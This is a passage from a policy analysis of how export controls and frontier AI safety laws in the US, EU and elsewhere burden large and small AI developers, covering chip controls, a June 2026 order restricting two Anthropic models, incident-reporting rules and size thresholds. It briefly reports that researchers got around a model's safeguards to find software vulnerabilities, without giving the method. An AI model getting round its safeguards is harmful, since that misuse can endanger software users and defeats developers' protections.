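Macedoni and Weinberger estimate that when other countries adopt their best standards, a country gains about a quarter as much as it would from adopting its own best standards, mostly because new high-quality firms enter the market. Governments that act alone ignore this benefit to others and regulate too little. When the researchers simulated Chile and Ecuador setting their standards jointly, both countries chose stricter standards than they would have alone, and both were better off. The two countries' standards still differed, so in this model governments can benefit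 from cooperating without adopting a single rule.

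## Export controls on chips and AI models

Export controls, unlike product standards, come from a firm's own government, and they can stop a sale that the buyer's government would welcome. They affect frontier AI because the United States restricts exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train their models. In June 2026, the US government also applied export controls to two models.

### What compliance involves

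Most American technology exports fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. An exporter has to classify each product against a list of technical specifications, check its customers against lists of restricted companies, and find out how they will use the product. Some combinations of product, destination, customer and use require a licence. The exporter must also keep records of its transactions, normally for five years. Weapons and some space technology fall under stricter State Department rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

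Few products need a licence, but each exporter must work out for itself whether a sale requires one. Mistakes can lead to fines, prison or the denial of future licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry Deep Dive Assessment* (2013), a handout for space companies.

Classification is a fixed cost, because a firm does it once per product however many units it sells. Screening software, trained staff and record-keeping systems are largely fixed costs too. Each new customer check or licence application adds a cost, but the work depends little on the size of the order. A firm selling one $50,000 instrument may fill in much the same application as a firm selling $50 million of equipment. In a survey reported by Export Compliance Daily's *More Companies Report Losing China Sales Due to Export Controls* (2025), 62% of respondents named checking customers in China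 as their hardest compliance task.

### Costs, delays and lost sales

The most detailed official figures on compliance costs are old and cover the space industry. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) used a mandatory survey that 202 companies and business units answered. Complying with export controls cost the industry an average of $49 million a year between 2003 and 2006, and the burden was significantly heavier for subcontractors and parts suppliers than for prime contractors. But a company's place in the supply chain is only a rough guide to its size.

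Companies also blamed ITAR for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over the period, about twelve times what they spent on compliance. The government had denied fewer than 1% of their ITAR licence applications, and they lost the sales mainly because decisions took so long. The companies estimated these losses themselves, and lost sales are not lost profit, but waiting for licences may well have hurt them more than the paperwork did.

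The Space Foundation (2019), a nonprofit that promotes the space industry, argued that ITAR is a barrier to entry because small firms lack the resources to comply. A larger official survey gives some reason to doubt this. The 2,325 small companies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry 'Deep Dive' Assessment* (2014) named domestic competition, labour costs, government budget cuts, healthcare and taxes as the top issues for their long-term survival, and export controls did not make the top five. However, a companion report from the Bureau found that only 26% of all respondents used the export control system for their space products. Some of the others may have had no interest in exporting, and some may have given up because of the rules.

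The latest evidence on delay is *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey of 31 exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The US Bureau of Industry and Security normally has 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. More than half of the respondents reported average waits of over 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. More than half had lost business because of delays.

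Official averages are much lower. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) cites BIS figures of 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025. The CSIS sample probably explains much of the gap, because two thirds of the firms were in the semiconductor industry and most sold to China, where waits were longest. Trade associations distributed the survey, and firms with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

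The CSIS survey cannot be used to compare large and small firms because 94% of respondents had more than 500 employees. Several respondents had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out the status of their license applications. CSIS thinks this puts smaller firms at a disadvantage, which seems right, although it did not ask smaller firms about it.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, compared listed American suppliers of Chinese companies restricted by BIS with similarly sized exporters to China in the same industry. The affected suppliers also cut ties with unrestricted Chinese customers, probably because they feared those customers would resell the technology to restricted companies. Three years later, the suppliers had not replaced the lost customers, either at home or in friendly countries. Their shares had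 an abnormal return of −2.5% after the announcements, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and the whole group $130 billion. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell.

The affected suppliers tended to be larger than other firms, so much of this loss fell on big companies. The suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* treats that as a sign against a "death spiral", in which lost sales reduce investment, which then leads to more lost sales.

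Basker and Kamal (2026) found in *CTRL+EXP+DEL* that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. After the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected firms also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries. By contrast, French firms that faced a disputed technical rule entered new markets.

None of these studies measures market shares, so they cannot show whether large exporters gained share from small ones. Controls may also move sales abroad. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that American controls reduced US chip exports to China, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. A control can therefore weaken one country's suppliers without reducing the number of suppliers worldwide.

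### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled where companies could install large numbers of advanced AI chips. Under the rule, the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, had a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

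A company could avoid these national caps by becoming a "validated end user", a trusted status that came in two forms:

| | Universal status | National status |
|---|---|---|
| Who could qualify | Companies based in the United States or the 18 allies | Companies based anywhere outside the embargoed countries |
| What it allowed | Data centres in any country outside the embargoed group, under one approval | Data centres in one country per approval |
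| Main limit | At least 75% of the company's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and at most 7% in any other single country | About 320,000 advanced chips per company in each country by the end of 2027 |

American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Both kinds of status required strict security and regular reports.

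The rule set no minimum size for universal status, but its percentage limits favoured large cloud companies. A company with a million chips could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, while one with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 there. A separate exception let a buyer obtain about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, so universal status would have added little for the smaller company. A young cloud company that wanted to build mainly in Malaysia could not have qualified.

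Critics therefore saw the status as favouring Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Defenders replied that chips are harder to steal or smuggle when kept in well-guarded data centres whose owners report to the US government, and that the exception protected small buyers. Microsoft said it could meet the security standards, but a month later asked the new administration to loosen the limits on countries outside the allied group. Oracle and Nvidia opposed the rule from the start.

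Nobody can test these predictions, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements would have applied. The Commerce Department said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed possible replacements, including one without the exceptions for small volumes of chips. Removing them would have hurt small buyers most.

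Chip policy since then has often depended on deals over particular products. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, but it later allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. The Progressive Policy Institute warned that such payments give the government a reason to approve harmful sales and to ask other companies for money. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, again for a share of the revenue, and in January 2026 BIS began to review such sales case by case. In an article for the Hudson Institute, Feith wrote that Nvidia's Blackwell chips remained off limits to China but that policy on advanced chips had become "less clear".

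BIS became less predictable for exporters. Several of CSIS's respondents said that applications to export to China seemed to stall at the final stage while BIS's leaders decided on policy. S&P Global (2026) reported that by July 2026 BIS had not added a company to its main restricted list for nine months, the longest gap since 2008, yet was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. BIS also began the year with a series of penalties, almost all for sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to Kharon (2026). Nvidia can negotiate with the White House over a single chip, but a small chip designer probably has to wait for a general rule.

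### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic, a leading American frontier developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for cyber defence.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

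The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the government had assessed the risks itself. He also said that the letter had not needed sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

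The legal basis was uncertain. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's question exports a model, because the user never receives its weights, the numbers that make it work. The Diffusion Rule had controlled the export of some weights, but that provision ended with the rest of the rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access.

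On 26 June the government let selected US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research.

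Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July, news came that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) says that an executive order of 2 June established only a voluntary framework, under which developers could show models to the government before release. But Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

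CSIS is right that the order's text disclaims any mandatory licensing, but its analysis stops in June, before the government approved OpenAI's broad launch and completed a framework that it declined to publish. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. No law requires every developer to obtain approval, but based on one order and one request, a developer that releases a powerful model against the government's wishes now has reason to expect a letter.

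CSIS also describes the directive as blocking "non-U.S. citizens", but the legal definition excludes permanent residents and includes organizations not incorporated in the United States.

### Whether a smaller developer could have waited

Anthropic lost its two newest models for 19 days but could keep selling its older ones. It also had staff it could reassign to the problem. In the month before the launch, it had moved people from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards.

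A developer with a single model, $200 million in the bank and costs of $40 million a month would use up about $25 million in 19 days without revenue, which would be painful but survivable. It would run out of money after five months, and more than half of CSIS's respondents reported average licence waits of over six months. On 12 June, nobody outside the government could know whether the wait would last weeks or months. Customers and investors might leave a small developer long before its money ran out.

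Some small developers would have found the order easier to obey. A company that sells to twenty American businesses and knows who uses its model at each one could block the foreign users and keep serving the rest. A small developer is also less likely to receive such an order, because the government was worried about unusually capable models. The most exposed firm would be a challenger that had just reached the frontier, with one model and little cash.

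That firm could not prepare by hiring a compliance specialist, because there was no published standard for what would trigger an order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the directive "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". A clear licensing rule might require more paperwork and still be easier for a small developer to survive. But the June directive is not evidence about diverging rules, since a single government caused the whole interruption.

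### When two governments give opposite orders

Export controls can force a company to break one country's law in order to obey another's. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organizations to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the victims sue. If BIS restricts a Chinese company, an American chipmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai may have to refuse that company's orders under US law and risk a lawsuit in China for refusing. More compliance work helps only if one of the governments grants an exception.

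This conflict mainly threatens large multinationals, which have staff, factories and money in both countries. A startup with no assets in China has little to lose there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so the conflict affects them less than it affects their chip suppliers.

Limits on foreign access could also clash with foreign regulators' powers to inspect models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them, including their source code, and fine developers that refuse. Under the June letter, Anthropic would probably have needed a US licence to let the Commission's evaluators use Fable. No clash occurred, because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, a month after the controls ended.

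Under a complete ban on foreign users, a developer can obey both governments only by withdrawing the model from Europe. Compliance would be harder if an American rule allowed sales to European customers but barred developers from sharing weights, or a version without safeguards, with European officials. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might have to give up either European sales or the US government's approval.

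American and European requirements do not conflict if the framework only lets American officials see a model first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the preview in the June order as this kind of early access. A developer could show its model to American officials before release and to European officials afterwards. The European Commission may also appoint outside experts, so American evaluators working in the United States might be able to satisfy both governments.

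Such a conflict could arise without either side intending it. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the June directive as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The conflict would at first burden only the few developers whose models both governments want to inspect, but a challenger that caught up with them would face it too.

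## Where AI laws agree, where they conflict and whom they exempt

Export controls can leave a developer unable to obey two governments at once. Laws written specifically for frontier models conflict much less, because legislators drafted them within a few years of each other and borrowed freely from one another.

The EU's AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires large developers to register from that day, and to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors from 2028. As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws fully in force.

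South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and require those that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

### What the laws have in common

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI: six state bills, the EU's code of practice, commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for developers to assess and reduce their models' risks, write a safety framework, and publish at least part of it. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

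The EU's version is the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. Following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which states their duties only briefly.

The frameworks differ more in what they cover. American state laws cover catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. EU rules also cover risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, and a single death can count as a serious incident.

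CSIS attributes the agreement to the people involved rather than to the Brussels effect. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported an earlier Californian bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code, and the same few companies commented on most of the drafts. Provisions that went well beyond the companies' existing practice tended to disappear. For example, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills includes that requirement. New York changed its law even after the governor had signed it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, which brought the law closer to California's.

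Laws that follow existing practice cost established developers little. The California Legislature notes in S.B. 53's findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A newcomer would have to build one from scratch. This resembles the strategy Salop and Scheffman described, in which a dominant firm gains from a standard it already meets. However, California exempts smaller developers from the safety framework requirement.

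Fritz and Giardini found much less agreement in their 11 rulebooks, which cover AI in general. Over 30% of China's requirements concern fairness, compared with 15% of the EU's. Over 40% of the EU's concern accountability. The two also pursue fairness differently. China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content and providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU bans practices such as social scoring and requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against bias in their training data. China also requires content moderation, and the EU also requires human oversight.

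These percentages count requirements but don't measure how hard each is to meet. Still, the two studies together suggest that the rules diverge more for companies that sell hiring tools or recommendation systems than for frontier developers. The Fortune article reports that American states passed at least 145 AI-related laws in 2025. Only three states have enacted frontier safety laws, and those laws are very similar.

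### One incident and its reports

Suppose that in 2028, when all three state laws apply, thieves copy the weights of a large American developer's most powerful model and use the model to attack a German hospital. A patient dies, and the thieves threaten other hospitals. The developer sells the model throughout the United States and Europe and has signed the EU code.

| Deadline | Rule regime | Recipient | What starts the clock |
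|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, New York and Illinois | A suitable authority, such as the police | Discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 72 hours | New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Having reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
| 72 hours | Illinois | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Having reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
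| 5 days | EU code | The European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Learning of the model's involvement in the security breach |
| 10 days | EU code | The same authorities | Learning of the model's involvement in the death |
| 15 days | California | The Office of Emergency Services | Discovering the incident |

CSIS lists the Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the first EU deadline would have been two days. If the thieves had also taken customers' conversations, the GDPR would normally have required a notice to a data protection authority within 72 hours.

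The developer could meet most of these deadlines with one document. The states require the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as an incident. The EU requires more in its first report, including the victims, the chain of events and the company's response, but a developer can say what it does not yet know. After the 24-hour warning, the developer could send the same report to all five or six offices, and it would satisfy them all if it was written within 72 hours and covered the EU's list and the states' few extra details.

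The EU's later requirements take more work. A signatory has to update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submit a final report, including an analysis of the root causes, within 60 days. A company with a dedicated safety staff can manage this, but in a company of fifty people, the people writing the reports may also be the ones trying to stop the thieves.

If the theft had hurt nobody, the EU code would still require a report within five days because it treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The state laws would not require one, because they cover theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in an analysis that amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer that reports only what the states require would therefore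 miss the EU deadline.

One accident can also require reports from several companies. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* distinguishes the reporting duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models from the one for high-risk systems. If software helping to run a power grid failed because of the model inside it, the software's provider and the model's developer might both have to report.

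### How many differences are contradictory

The table sorts the main differences between the three state laws and the EU code.

| Requirement | Where it applies | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All four | Duplicate |
| Report on each new model | All four | Duplicate |
| Incident reports | All four | Duplicate |
| Regular summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Three states | Duplicate |
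| Statement of ownership and contacts, with a fee | New York and Illinois | Additional |
| Annual independent audit | Illinois | Additional |
| Risk summaries in machine-readable form | Illinois | Additional |
| Assessment of wider risks to society | EU | Additional |
| Technical documentation kept for ten years | EU | Additional |

Four of these nine rules are duplicate, five are additional and none is contradictory. Dividing the rules more finely would add to the first two groups but not to the third. Most of the small differences in wording just make one law stricter than the other. For example, New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework, while California requires only a description of their approach, so a framework written for New York will also satisfy California.

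Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws form a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model, since the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two state laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say the law adds to an emerging patchwork. They are looking at different parts of the law. The definitions are nearly identical, but the audit requirement is new, and complying with it probably costs more than all the duplicate filings together.

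The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, see unredacted documents, and assess both compliance and internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The EU code also calls for outside evaluators in some cases, but they test the model rather than the company's compliance, so neither review can replace the other, though one contractor might do both.

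A developer can skip the EU's outside evaluation if it cannot find suitable experts or if its model is similar to one already considered safe. The second exception is probably easier for an established developer to use, because it knows how its own earlier models were built and tested. A newcomer would have to compare its model with a competitor's, which it may know little about.

The rules could still truly contradict each other over secrecy. The state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The EU code lets them redact incident reports to comply with other EU law but has no matching exception for foreign law. If the US government forbade a developer to share details that the European AI Office wanted, the code would not excuse the omission.

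China imposes further requirements, including content moderation, but a developer can usually meet them with filters that it applies only there. The difficulty is mostly commercial and political. A company may not want to censor answers for one government, even if no other government forbids it.

### Who is exempt

Several of these laws set their size thresholds by the number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. In the EU, lighter duties on technical documentation and copyright apply from 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), and the main duties apply from 10^25. The European AI Office can also apply the main duties to a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk. South Korea's main safety duties start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. China's measures have no such threshold, so a startup that offers a chatbot to the public may have to register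 it, just as a large firm would.

The three American states classify developers by training compute and revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figures.

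Frontier developers below the revenue line have some duties, although CSIS writes that California covers only models from developers above it. They must publish a short report on each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They don't need a safety framework, quarterly risk summaries or, in Illinois, an audit. The civil fines for breaking the safety rules apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face a fine under it.

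#### When thresholds help challengers

If state laws exempt developers below a revenue threshold, passing more of them could make the market less concentrated. Suppose the full duties in one state cost $15 million a year. That would be 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $300 million and 0.05% for one that earns $30 billion. Without an exemption, the smaller company would bear the heavier burden relative to its revenue, as the entry model predicts. With the smaller company exempt, if ten states passed laws with separate costs of this size, the larger company would pay $150 million a year and the smaller one almost nothing.

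The advantage is small, because $150 million is only 0.5% of the larger company's revenue. But it shows that counting laws is a poor way to predict their effect on competition. The exemption also does not help a small laboratory that a large company controls, because their revenues count together. And the EU's 10^25 threshold does not depend on revenue, so a young developer that sells in Europe may have to meet the EU's full requirements years before it has any obligations under the American state laws.

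Developers with revenue just above $500 million may face the heaviest burden. New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers proportional shares of the cost of running their programmes, but neither legislature specified what the shares should be proportional to. If a programme cost $10 million a year and covered five developers, each would pay $2 million under equal shares, but the smallest would pay far less if shares were based on revenue. A company that had just crossed the threshold would also have to produce its first safety framework and hire its first auditor.

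#### Whether firms would stay small

Size thresholds can give companies a reason not to grow. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees. An unusually large number of firms stopped just short of 50. They estimated that the laws cost the firms they covered the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that small firms gained while workers lost the most.

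A frontier developer has less reason to stay below a regulatory threshold than a French workshop with 49 employees, which may not expect to grow much anyway. Suppose the developer has revenue of $490 million, keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, and would face $15 million a year in new compliance costs once it crossed the threshold. It would need another $75 million in revenue to recover that cost. A company growing by half every year would add that much within months, and its investors would be unlikely to want it to stay small to save $15 million.

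The computing power threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer chooses the size of its training run in advance. It could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and stay outside the state laws whatever its revenue. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this, but a developer that could build a leading model below the threshold would lose little by doing so.

#### Whether thresholds reach frontier models

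Most large models seem to fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above it and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. The three were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are outside estimates, so the true numbers may differ.

Most duties in the state laws apply to particular models. A company that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, but its framework, model reports and incident reports have to cover only models above that threshold. California encourages developers to report incidents involving their other models but does not require it. On Epoch AI's figures, about fifteen large models therefore fall outside the main American safety laws, unless later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the statutes count toward the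 threshold, took some of them over it.

The EU's lower threshold covers both groups. It is less likely to miss a dangerous model, but it may include models no longer near the frontier.

The American laws will probably exempt more models as training becomes more efficient. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability halved each year, a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10^26 operations would take only 0.75 × 10^26 two years later and would be exempt.

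The California Legislature anticipated the problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Computing power is easier for developers to predict than for outsiders to check, because developers can plan their training runs but outsiders often have to rely on estimates. Testing the finished model's abilities would identify dangerous models more directly, but a developer would learn whether the law applied only after paying for the training.

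Lowering the American compute threshold to 10^25 operations without a revenue test would cover more of the dangerous models, but also more small challengers. Keeping the revenue test would exempt those challengers even if their models were just as dangerous. Governments would face this trade-off even if their rules were identical.

### Ways to reconcile the laws

#### Federal preemption

Supporters of preemption want Congress to replace state AI laws with one national law. The Fortune article compares AI with aviation and medicines, where companies follow national safety rules. It also suggests protecting companies from liability if they carry out reasonable bias tests and impact assessments. A single law would remove duplicate filings and prevent states from adding more audits.

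Opponents worry that Congress would remove the state rules and put little in their place. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Springfield Business Journal reported. CSIS values the states as places to test different rules. Stricter ideas have mostly failed there while more modest ones have spread, giving Congress a tested model.

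A bipartisan draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, follows that model. According to CSIS, it adopts the core of the state frontier laws and would block state laws on AI development for three years. That would help frontier developers, though they already face few differences between state laws. A startup with a hiring tool might gain little, since rules on how employers use AI may not count as laws on AI development. Yet supporters of preemption usually cite such startups. Preemption would not narrow the gap between American and European rules, and state laws could start to diverge again after three years.

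For small developers, the exemptions in a federal law matter more than the number of state laws it replaces. A federal law without a revenue threshold could cost them more than three state laws that mostly exempt them.

#### Deemed compliance

All three state laws already allow a limited form of recognition called deemed compliance, in which a developer that obeys a suitable federal rule counts as obeying the state's rule too. In California and New York, this covers only incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois would extend it to the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits as strict as Illinois's.

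This approach saves paperwork without making a state give up its standards, but it depends on a federal rule that does not yet exist. It also lets a state punish a developer for breaking that rule. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes that Illinois could enforce federal requirements that the federal government has chosen to ignore. Readers may see that as a flaw or as the main benefit, depending on their view of state regulation.

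None of the three states accepts compliance with another's law in place of compliance with its own. A developer that has reported an incident to New York within 72 hours must still report it to California, which requires almost the same information within 15 days.

#### Recognition across borders

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from the one that became law, would have gone further by counting a developer as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked California for something similar in 2025.

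The case for recognizing a foreign rule is strong where that rule is stricter, and the EU covers more risks than Illinois does. But the EU's reports go to European officials, and the code allows ten days to report a death, while Illinois now allows 72 hours. A state that relied on the EU would lose early warning unless it also asked for copies. The bill would also have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, so a legislator could support recognition and still oppose the bill.

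Mutual recognition would probably help small AI developers less than it helps small exporters of goods, because the thresholds differ. An American startup with a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under California's frontier law, so the EU would have no Californian compliance to recognize. Recognition would mostly benefit developers large enough to fall under both regimes.

#### Crosswalks and shared forms

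A crosswalk is a table that matches each requirement in one set of rules with its counterpart in another. Singapore's media and technology regulator and the US standards agency NIST made one for their voluntary AI testing and risk management frameworks. Fritz and Giardini favour such links between frameworks because they consider a universal AI rulebook neither realistic nor desirable.

Crosswalks, tables that match one government's rules to another's, are cheap to produce and leave each government free to set its own rules. They reduce the cost of finding out what a rule requires, which matters most to a company without lawyers in every country. But a crosswalk has no legal force, so the company must still prove its compliance to each regulator, and the table must be updated whenever a rule changes.

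A shared form would go a little further. In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents that follows the code's list of questions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The three American states leave their agencies to set up the reporting process, so the agencies could probably accept the EU template without new legislation, adding a line for the few extra details they need. A developer would still have to meet each deadline, but it could fill in one form.

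## Compliance costs beside the cost of building a frontier model

Shared forms and recognition agreements save developers some compliance work. Whether that work ever kept a firm from building frontier models depends on the firm's other costs, which were already large before governments began to regulate AI.

### Why few firms reach the frontier

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a large model into three parts. Training is expensive, and the developer has to do it before selling anything. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as medical advice, costs much less, and answering one more request costs very little. A firm with many customers can spread the training cost over all of them. It can also spread that cost over many lines of business, because the same model can edit text, check code and plan holidays.

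One estimate, now out of date, put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million. The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to a chart by Poleg.

The final training run is also a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on other work, including experiments, artificial training data and models it never released.

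Spending has since grown very fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That was more than the $8.945 billion the company reported for the first half of the year in its filing for a stock market listing (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026)). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, Epoch AI reports. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) concludes that competing with the leaders takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

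Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI compared their spending with Anthropic's.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
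| Computing to run models for users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 | 48 | 72 |

These accounts qualify the claim that serving customers is cheap. For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent 60 cents on running its models and MiniMax spent 72 cents, though some of that probably went toward serving free users. Large developers still have an advantage, because research is the biggest expense and does not grow with each customer, but the advantage is smaller than in ordinary software.

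Data and talent add to the cost of entry. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while other developers increasingly have to ask permission. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Experienced researchers are scarce and prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models, including GPT-4.

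### Competition and the current leaders

High fixed costs limit the number of competitors but don't stop them from competing hard. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that users rated above the original GPT-4. The top four developers' models were so close that users preferred the first to the fourth only 57.7% of the time. All four developers had released or updated their best model within the previous three months. In less than 20 months, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%.

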